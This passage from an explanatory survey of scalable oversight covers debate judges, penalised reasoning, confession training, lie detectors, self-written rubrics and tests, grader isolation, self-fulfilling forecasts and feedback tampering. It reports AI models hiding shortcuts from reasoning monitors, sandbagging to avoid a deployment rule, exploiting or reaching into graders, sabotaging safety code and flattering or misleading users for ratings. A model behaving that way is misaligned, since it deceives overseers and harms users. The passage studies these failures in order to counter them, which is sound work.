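*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for having judges read the source material themselves. Judges of varying ability answered questions about an article. Every judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the article itself and worse when it had to rely on arguments and quotations from a stronger model.

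The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could also consult the source, but they had only three minutes to read a long passage and an argument. Kenton and colleagues' judges read the article without any argument. This suggests that a judge should reach a provisional verdict from the record before reading the model's account, although neither study tested that order. Warning a judge not to trust the account is less reliable. *Gaming the Judge* found that such warnings reduced wrong approvals but didn't eliminate them, and it recommends checking claims against observable evidence.

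Records have gaps as well. A log can show that an agent opened three scientific papers, but not whether it interpreted them correctly. If the agent can edit the log, the log becomes part of the agent's account. Test results cover only what the tests examine, which is why students missed faults in programs they had run.

### Having an opponent contest the account

When the record is too long or technical for the judge, another model can look for what the account leaves out. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions.

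Kenton and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on nine sets of two-option questions, including mathematics, logic, science and reading. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat under those conditions. A harder test is whether debate beats letting the judge answer alone. When only the debaters could read the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On text questions without an article, it helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. The other two judges, Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, did better alone.

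Debate was therefore most useful for bringing evidence to a judge that lacked it. A tool also showed the judges whether each quotation appeared in the article. This prevents invented quotations but not misleading selections, which an opponent has a reason to point out.

In practice, a model usually argues for the answer it believes. In these cases, Kenton and colleagues found that judges were as likely to accept a wrong answer from a lone consultant as a right one. With debate, judges accepted somewhat fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. The table illustrates the difference with invented acceptance rates for a model that answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, as Gemini Pro 1.5 did on the text questions without an article.

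| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 63 of 84 | 12 of 16 | 84% | 67 |
| Debate | 56 of 84 | 4 of 16 | 93% | 68 |

Debate and consultancy produce almost the same number of correct verdicts. But the consultancy judge's approval doesn't make an answer more likely to be right, because 84% of the answers were right before the judge saw them. Training on the consultancy judge's verdicts would reward three times as many wrong answers as training on verdicts from debate.

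Other experiments also suggest that a lone advocate is a poor source of feedback. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews studies in which human judges, too, were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. The consultant caused many of their errors by obscuring relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate.

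Kenton and colleagues tested only models that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts, and the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only once such training is complete. Two findings are mildly discouraging. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments, a rough substitute for training, didn't make the verdicts more accurate, and three rounds of argument worked no better than one. The debaters had also been trained to be honest, which may have put whichever one had to defend the wrong answer at a disadvantage.

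An opponent can't expose a mistake that both models share. If both treat the migration program's failure report as complete, neither will point out the records that the program dropped without warning. Using models from different families may help, but the experiments with panels of judges showed that such models often make the same errors.

### What happens when developers penalise the reasoning

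Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and it sometimes shows that they are taking a shortcut. Developers can read it to find misconduct that is not visible in the final result, and they may then want to penalise what they find.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The paper gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

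Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. Solution features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change.

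If shortcuts became 26% more common, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 89 of the 100 and about 80 of the 126 would have appeared in the reasoning, so someone counting these mentions would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by 10%.

The model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 1 only 30% of the time, and mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward by 0.5. Honest work then earns 0.3 on average, a mentioned shortcut earns 0.5, and an unmentioned one earns 1. Raising the penalty to 0.8 would make honest work better than a mentioned shortcut, but an unmentioned shortcut would still earn the most.

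The penalty also makes the reasoning less useful as evidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 solutions take a shortcut, and the reasoning never mentions a shortcut that didn't happen.

| Share of shortcuts not mentioned | Solutions with no mention | Shortcuts among them |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 822 | 22 (2.7%) |
| 36.4% | 873 | 73 (8.3%) |
| 100% | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

If the penalty eventually stopped the model from ever mentioning shortcuts, reading its reasoning would not help a judge tell whether it had taken one. The chance that it had would still be 20%, the same as before anyone read the reasoning. A judge with no other evidence could not falsify the verdict "no shortcut". An admission would still be strong evidence, since the model would have made it despite the penalty, but the model would no longer make any.

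Hiding the reasoning from the judge may not fully solve the problem. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties on reasoning led models to obscure it, and later work suggesting that penalties based only on the final output can have a similar effect.

### Rewarding honest reports

Developers can also do the reverse and reward admissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test of this idea with a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

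1. The model answers a request and receives its usual reward for the answer.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model must list the instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one and note any uncertainties.
3. A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty.
4. The trainer applies this reward only to the confession, so an admission can't raise or lower the reward for the answer.

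Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for reporting their own offence and still keep the proceeds. They expect the model to be honest because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie.

Their argument allows for a judge that makes mistakes. Suppose that on a hard programming task, the model has a 10% chance of writing a correct solution and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake one. Training then favours the fake. A denial in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can easily point to where it cheated, and the judge can easily check that. If an honest confession succeeds 90% of the time, training favours confessing.

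This works only if the two rewards are separate. If the model lost its reward of 1 for the fake when it confessed, confessing would earn it 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, compared with 0.5 for a denial. The model would then have the same reason to stay silent as it had under Google's accidental penalty.

OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences regardless of their actual length. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of them.

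Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Read literally, this is a share of all answers, not of violations, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of its answers and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of its answers.

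OpenAI reports that most of the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that confession training made the model much more likely to state plainly that its misconduct had broken an instruction. The training had little effect when there was nothing to confess, because the model rarely reported violations it hadn't committed even before training.

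Results got worse on one test, in which the model could deliberately do badly to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to avoid the rule. That motive is much harder for a judge to verify than the wrong answers are.

Confessions don't prevent misconduct or replace reading the model's reasoning. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the model's confession, its reasoning, or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though some of those tests measured whether it could tell what had influenced the model, not whether the model had broken a rule. In other cases the confession helped. OpenAI found that confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning, which would be useful if future models reason in ways that people can't read.

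The model writes its confession in the same conversation as its answer. Barak and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model still has access to the internal activity that produced the answer. But self-attribution bias can also make a model too lenient in this setting. They haven't yet compared confessions about a model's own work with confessions about another model's work, which would help show which effect is larger.

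The same parameters produce the answer and the confession, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. The adapter is switched off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't change that work.

### Lie detectors in preference training

A lie detector looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity instead of asking for a report. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a way to use one when preparing preference data:

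1. Researchers train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using responses that they know to be truthful or deceptive.
2. The classifier examines pairs of responses, each with one truthful and one deceptive response.
3. If it flags a response, a careful and expensive evaluator scores that response. A cheap evaluator, who is easy to fool, scores the rest.
4. The scores determine which response in each pair counts as preferred, and the trainer uses the pairs to train a reward model and then the policy.

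The team simulated both evaluators with fixed scores: 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. The probability of preferring one response to another depended on the difference between their scores, so a missed lie beat the truth with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%, while a caught lie did so about 12% of the time.

With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of responses containing an undetected lie after training fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is high for a detector that misses only 1% of lies. The rate was probably this high because the few lies the detector missed in the training data usually ranked above truthful responses, so training could teach the policy to tell that kind of lie.

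The team also tried giving flagged responses a low score instead of using the expensive evaluator. This worked about as well when the detector caught nearly all lies. But a detector trained on a different kind of data from the responses it was checking could flag so many truthful responses that the method became impractical.

Hollinsworth and colleagues use the detector only to label data, never as a direct penalty while the policy is learning. In their experiments, Wong and colleagues instead penalised a policy whenever a similar detector fired. The policy first learned to exploit the detector's existing mistakes, and later its internal activity changed in ways that made the detector less likely to fire. Labelling the data in advance avoids that direct pressure, although the policy can still learn from the detector's mistakes through the reward model.

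### What checks the honesty reward

The reward for a confession also comes from a judge that reads the model's account. The judge scores how complete and well supported the explanation is, and OpenAI expects the truth to be the easiest explanation to support. OpenAI says the judge doesn't need information about whether the model really followed its instructions.

That expectation is reasonable when the evidence is in the conversation, as it was with the miscounted sentences, but weaker when the evidence is elsewhere. If a judge confirmed only 40% of honest admissions but accepted 50% of false denials, training would favour denial, by Barak and colleagues' reasoning. The reward would not reveal this, because the judge would count every false denial it accepted as an honest report.

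The judge can also reward a confession that is sincere but wrong. Suppose the migration program drops 1,000 records without reporting an error. The agent believes it moved everything and says so, and the log contains nothing to contradict it. A judge that reads the log and the confession would approve both. A lie detector wouldn't help, because the agent isn't lying.

Wen and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested a detector of this kind on programs. It had been almost perfect at recognising bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on faulty programs from a model trained with ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues don't establish why, but the second model may have had no internal sign of deception to detect. Their result suggests that developers should test lie detectors on errors that arise in normal training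 as well as on planted lies.

The evidence that confessions are honest comes from checks outside the reward. In the word-count experiment, a stronger evaluator measured how often the confessions were right. In the other tests, researchers had defined in advance what would count as misconduct. These checks can show that the honesty reward has failed, but only for misconduct someone thought to test for. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions have the same limit, since a model may answer honestly about the instructions on its list and never mention a problem nobody asked about.

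## Outputs that change the tests, facts or preferences used for grading

Even a judge who reads an output accurately can give a misleading grade if the output has changed what the judge compares it with. A program can alter the tests that check it, a forecast can affect the event it predicts, and an assistant can change the preferences of the user who rates it.

### Grading criteria the model writes itself

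For tasks without a single right answer, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a number of points. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, 1 for clear language and 1 for advice to consult a pharmacist. An answer that meets only the last two criteria gets a reward of 0.2. If the model had written the rubric and listed only those two, the same answer would get a reward of 1, even though the judge marked both criteria correctly.

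*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes systems that revise their rubrics as the policy improves. One system replaced the vague criterion "Ensure mathematical accuracy" with one that named the answer, 144. Vague text can't satisfy the new criterion, but if 144 is wrong, the rubric rewards a mistake. Shan and Shao warn that changing the rubric and the policy together can create a feedback loop in which the criteria drift.

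One proposal is to measure drift with a fixed set of old answers. The trainer scores these answers at the start and again later, and the drift is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. Nobody has yet validated this measure. It would also miss a judge that became equally lenient towards every answer, because adding the same amount to each score leaves the correlation unchanged.

Writing the rubric before training and never changing it stops the policy from editing the standard, but the policy can still exploit what the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with fixed rubrics. At regular intervals, three frontier models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these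 credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

The stronger judge didn't make up for gaps in the rubrics. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges that rated overall quality without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content, which favours long answers with many claims.

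Several newer methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so the policy doesn't keep training on the same list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the policy's errors but preserves the original requirements, which limits how much the standard can change.

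*Rubric Dropout* also includes a useful way to detect exploitation. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers as the training judge. A widening gap between their scores is a sign of exploitation, because a judge that is always a little too generous produces a constant gap.

### Tests written by the model being tested

Programming tasks raise the same problem when one model writes both the program and its tests. Almost any sorting program, for example, would pass a test that sorts an empty list. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that can see its own code will drift towards trivial tests, because the reward for passing them offsets any penalty for writing weak ones. Hiding the code from the model while it writes the tests prevents this, but the tests then become generic and miss bugs specific to the program.

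Their solution is to train two models with opposing rewards:

1. The code model writes several programs for a problem.
2. The test model reads each program and writes five tests aimed at its weaknesses.
3. The trainer runs each test on a known correct solution. It discards tests that don't run and corrects any wrong expected answers.
4. The trainer runs the programs on the remaining tests. The code model earns more when its programs pass, and the test model earns more when they fail.

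Without the third step, the test model could succeed by writing tests that require wrong answers. It also earns reward for writing valid tests. The trainer keeps tests that earlier programs failed, so that old bugs don't return. At three model sizes, the code models did better than models trained on human-written tests.

However, the method needs a correct solution to every training problem. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a single model as both coder and tester, but it also relies on outside information, in this case a set of trusted tests. It counts a program as correct only if the program passes those tests, and it rewards the model's own tests for distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones. Separating the two roles therefore seems to matter less than having some evidence that neither role produced. For a problem nobody has solved,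 opposing rewards would encourage harder tests but couldn't guarantee that those tests were correct.

### Keeping the program away from its grader

Even excellent tests are unreliable if the program can change their results. Some systems run the program and its grader in the same process, where they share memory and permissions, so the program may be able to affect the record of which tests it passed. The remedy is to run the program in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which it can't reach the tests, the results or the timer. The grader runs outside the sandbox, sends inputs to the program and compares its outputs with the expected answers.

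Weak isolation between a model and its grader can lead to more than undeserved rewards. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks they knew could be exploited. Once the model had learned to exploit the graders, it also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for instance by sabotaging code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable prevented most of this other misbehavior, but not the exploitation. According to OpenAI, agents under evaluation in July 2026 changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

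In a much simpler setting, researchers can measure the gap between what the grader sees and what the agent achieved. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small grid games from 2017 for language models. In one game, Tomato Watering, the agent can water tomato plants or use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The observed reward depends on how the plants look, and the hidden reward depends on how many the agent has watered.

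| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The model with the highest observed reward did the least real watering. But the prompts never told the models what the game was for, so a model that used the bucket wasn't disobeying an instruction. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the highest possible observed reward is about 55, so GPT-5-mini was far from making full use of the bucket.

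They trained models on a boat-racing game, but not on this one. In the boat-racing game, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22, while their hidden reward ended near zero. These models showed no such gap before training, so optimising the observed reward produced it.

Isolation ensures that the grader records the results accurately, but the tests may still be too easy to pass. Developers can write the tests before the model starts work and keep them hidden from it. If the hidden tests supply the reward, training on that reward still pushes the policy toward whatever they check, so they can't also serve as a held-out check.

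### Forecasts that help make themselves true

A sandbox can't isolate a forecast from the world if people act on the forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% if the forecast is below 50%, because readers stay calm, but 95% if the forecast is 50% or more, because it alarms them.

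Two forecasts are self-consistent in this example. If the AI says 10%, the chance is 10%, and if it says 95%, the chance is 95%. Oesterheld and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points and treat them as honest, because each matches what the forecaster believes once it has made the forecast.

To grade the AI, the newspaper could use the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. The penalty is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty for each honest forecast is:

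- **Forecast of 10%:** 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09
- **Forecast of 95%:** 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

An AI trained to minimise the penalty would forecast 95% and help cause the run. Its record would look excellent, because runs would occur about as often as it predicted. The record wouldn't show that the bank would probably have been safe if the AI had said 10%.

### Why honesty may not earn the best score

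The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what it believes. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. If q is the real chance of the event, the average penalty has two parts:

average penalty = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the forecast's inaccuracy, and the second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is greatest when q is 0.5. Normally the forecaster can't change q, so it can reduce only the first part. If the forecast influences q, the forecaster can also lower its penalty by making the event more predictable, even if the forecast becomes somewhat less accurate.

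For example, suppose q = 0.3 + 0.5p, so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the real chance. The only honest forecast is 0.6, the value at which p equals q.

| Forecast, p | Real chance, q | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The best-scoring forecast is 100%, although the forecaster knows that the real chance will be 80%.

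Switching to another ordinary scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. If an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, designers can find a rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as they like. But such a rule is impractical because it penalizes errors far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

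A different training procedure can remove the incentive. The trainer records what happens after one forecast and then chooses the next forecast as if those chances were fixed. In the example above, a first forecast of 0.2 leads to a real chance of 0.4, so the next forecast is 0.4. The following forecasts are 0.5 and 0.55, and the sequence approaches 0.6. In the bank example, the procedure would settle on 10% or 95%, depending on where it started. The procedure could still end in a run, but it wouldn't favour the run for being easier to predict.

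*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) considers forecasts that give a separate probability for each way people might respond. During an epidemic, for example, a forecaster could give one probability of a surge with social distancing and another without it. If the forecast affects cases only through the decision about distancing, it doesn't change either of the true probabilities, so a correct forecast always exists.

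Ordinary scoring rules may reward a false forecast. Suppose that the chance of a surge is 50% with distancing and 100% without it, and that the government chooses whichever option has the lower forecast. An honest forecaster says 50% and 100%, the government imposes distancing, and the average penalty is 0.25. A dishonest forecaster says 100% with distancing and 99% without. The government then doesn't impose distancing, so the false claim about distancing is never tested. The surge arrives, and the penalty is only 0.0001.

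One repair that Boeken and colleagues propose is to tie the forecaster's score to how good the result is for the decision maker. Another is to score only an estimate of the forecast's inaccuracy, leaving out the event's uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event with forecast p and true probability q, an unbiased estimate can be made from two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, under the same forecast, because (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages to (p − q)². But a single bank run provides only one outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, offers a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation, but in a model that includes audits.

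### Feedback from an audience

A model can also respond to its effects on the world without any further training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter. It can retrieve its earlier posts and make the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. The engagement figures are accurate but don't measure toxicity, so checking them more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem.

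The paper calls this in-context reward hacking because the model's parameters stay the same and only the text in its context changes. The agent can use feedback to refine one output, such as a post, or to change how it acts in general. The team's slides, *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, report that both effects grew with more rounds of feedback and that neither better prompts nor larger models solved the problem.

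Testing an agent only once in each situation would miss the effect. Pan, Jones and colleagues therefore recommend running evaluations for more rounds, simulating several kinds of feedback loop and adding unusual observations. For example, a developer could compare an agent's first post with its twentieth and measure toxicity separately from engagement.

### Learning a goal from people the agent can influence

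Engagement is a fixed goal that the agent pursues by changing the world. An agent that learns its goal from people may be able to change the goal itself. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that a safe learning process should have:

- It is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions can reveal the right reward function but can't determine it.
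- It is **unriggable** if the reward function the agent can expect to learn, averaged over what it might observe, is the same whatever it does. Otherwise the process is riggable.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so success is worth 10 under the banker goal and 1 under the doctor goal. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say.

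| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, with both answers equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is an independent 50–50 chance | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents agree, the child learns the same answer from either one. When their answers are independent, they may differ. The choice of parent then determines the career, but the child can't know in advance which parent will give the easier goal. In the last row, the child knows that the mother will, and so asks her.

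An agent with a riggable goal may act against every goal it could end up with. Suppose asking the mother loses 1 point under either goal. Under the banker goal, asking her is worth 9 points and asking the father is worth 10. Under the doctor goal, the values are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better under both goals, but the child still asks the mother because it compares 9 points as a future banker with 1 point as a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice when it acts optimally.

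The agent may also avoid learning. In one of their simulations, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew this. As long as it asked neither, it gave each goal equal weight, so going straight for the banker's money was worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would have set its goal to doctor, which was worth less than 1. So the agent never asked, and it earned −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given.

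An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

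Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what people would have said without the agent's interference. They use the example of a note in an envelope that sets the agent's reward. If someone wrote the note an hour ago, the agent can only find out what was written. If someone will write it an hour from now, the agent could write it instead. But if the goal is whatever someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, forging the note would be pointless. Fixing a rubric before an answer exists has the same purpose.

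Making the goal uninfluenceable has a serious drawback. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers must therefore define the goal carefully in advance, and they lose an easy way to correct it.

### When preferences change

People's preferences also change for ordinary reasons, so a designer can't always treat the original ones as correct. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model of states, actions and rewards by letting the person's reward function change, partly in response to what the AI does.

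In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates further exposure at +100. Each rating accurately reports what Bob thinks at the time. An AI that maximizes the sum of these ratings gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so it will change him even though he objects at the start.

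Using only Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into it and keep him there. Making the system plan only one step ahead doesn't reliably help either, because clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

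Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would consider the policy at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test.

### Training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The team acknowledges that this setting is unrealistic.

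In another setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward it, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice while behaving well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely differed from the original model's, so a developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

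Mixing in ordinary safety data reduced the harm only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better but could backfire. In a booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming to have booked a ticket, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip after a booking failed.

These users were language models, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many real people would respond the same way, but it does show that training can find a small group whose ratings are easy to influence. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will grade it.

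A less extreme version of the problem appeared in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Çağatan and Zhao cite the flattery of OpenAI's chat models that year as an example of reward hacking. OpenAI said in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The episode is evidence that user ratings can encourage flattery at scale, but not that the model changed anyone's lasting preferences.

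### Influence that people want

Forbidding all influence on preferences would rule out some of the most useful things an assistant can do. A good teacher can make a pupil care about a subject, and therapy may help someone stop wanting what harms them. Carroll and colleagues note that such influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

They also point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose a child rates piano practice at −100 before starting lessons and comes to rate it at +100 afterward, which are the same numbers as Bob's. A training process that receives only the ratings can't distinguish the music teacher from the source of conspiracy theories, and the cautious rule that protects Bob would also forbid the lessons.

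Carroll and colleagues suggest, as an extension, letting people express preferences about how their preferences change. A child who dislikes practising might still want to become someone who enjoys it, while Bob might not want to become a conspiracy theorist. These preferences would distinguish the two cases, but an assistant could influence them too. Designers would still have to decide which version of a person has the authority to approve the change.

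## Learning from feedback on something other than the current action

An assistant that changes its user's mind before asking for a rating has influenced that rating. An agent gains less from tampering with feedback if the feedback is about something it didn't do. Decoupled feedback let the robot learn about the shower from the kitchen, and the same idea can apply to actions. In decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues, the agent gets feedback on an action other than the one it takes. The method works with ordinary neural networks.

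### Taking one action and asking about another

Approval here means a supervisor's rating of an action in a given situation, including its long-term consequences. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The policy samples an action to take.
2. It independently samples a second action, the query, using the same probabilities. The two may turn out to be the same.
3. The agent carries out the first action, which may tamper with the channel that delivers ratings.
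4. The supervisor rates the query, and the rating arrives through that channel.
5. The trainer makes the query more or less likely, depending on the rating. The rating doesn't count for or against the action the agent took.

In standard training, the agent always queries the supervisor about the action it takes, so a tampering action inflates its own rating. The agent could avoid this by describing a proposed action and waiting for a rating before doing anything. That rating is sound even if the action would tamper, because the tampering hasn't happened yet. But this means waiting for the supervisor at every step, which Uesato and colleagues consider impractical. Decoupled approval has a similar effect and lets the supervisor rate queries later.

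They give an example with two actions, which we can call working and tampering. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but if the agent has just tampered, the channel adds 10 to whatever rating it delivers. Suppose the policy currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action rated | True approval | Average rating, standard training | Average rating, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
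| Working | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Standard training favours tampering by 9 points. With decoupled approval, there is a 50% chance that the agent has just tampered, whichever action the query is about. The average feedback for working and for tampering therefore rises by 5 points each, and working keeps its true lead of 1. If the policy tampered with probability p, both averages would rise by 10p.

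Raising every action's rating by the same amount doesn't change the average update, because the actions' probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't all increase. A single update can still mislead, since an agent that tampers and happens to ask about tampering will receive a rating of 10.

This protection is easy to lose by accident. Uesato and colleagues also made a version based on Q-learning. The policy changes during training, and when it mostly tampers, its queries are also mostly about tampering, so inflated ratings accumulate on that action. They corrected this by giving larger updates to actions that are rarely queried. In the two-action example, they ran each method 100 times from random starting values. The learner preferred working on more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs with the correction, in 15% without it, and in none when the query was always the action taken.

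### When the inflation doesn't cancel

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of an equal rise is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only the ratings of queries about themselves.

Suppose that tampering adds 10 to ratings of tampering but nothing to ratings of working. Working then averages 1 and tampering averages 10p, where p is the fraction of the time that the policy tampers. Working has the higher average as long as p is below 10%. Above 10%, training favours tampering, which makes it more common and raises its average rating further. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee may still be possible when such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved one.

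The method also needs accurate ratings. A supervisor can judge an action the agent took partly by what happened next, but has to predict the consequences of a query the agent didn't carry out.

### Apples and movable blocks

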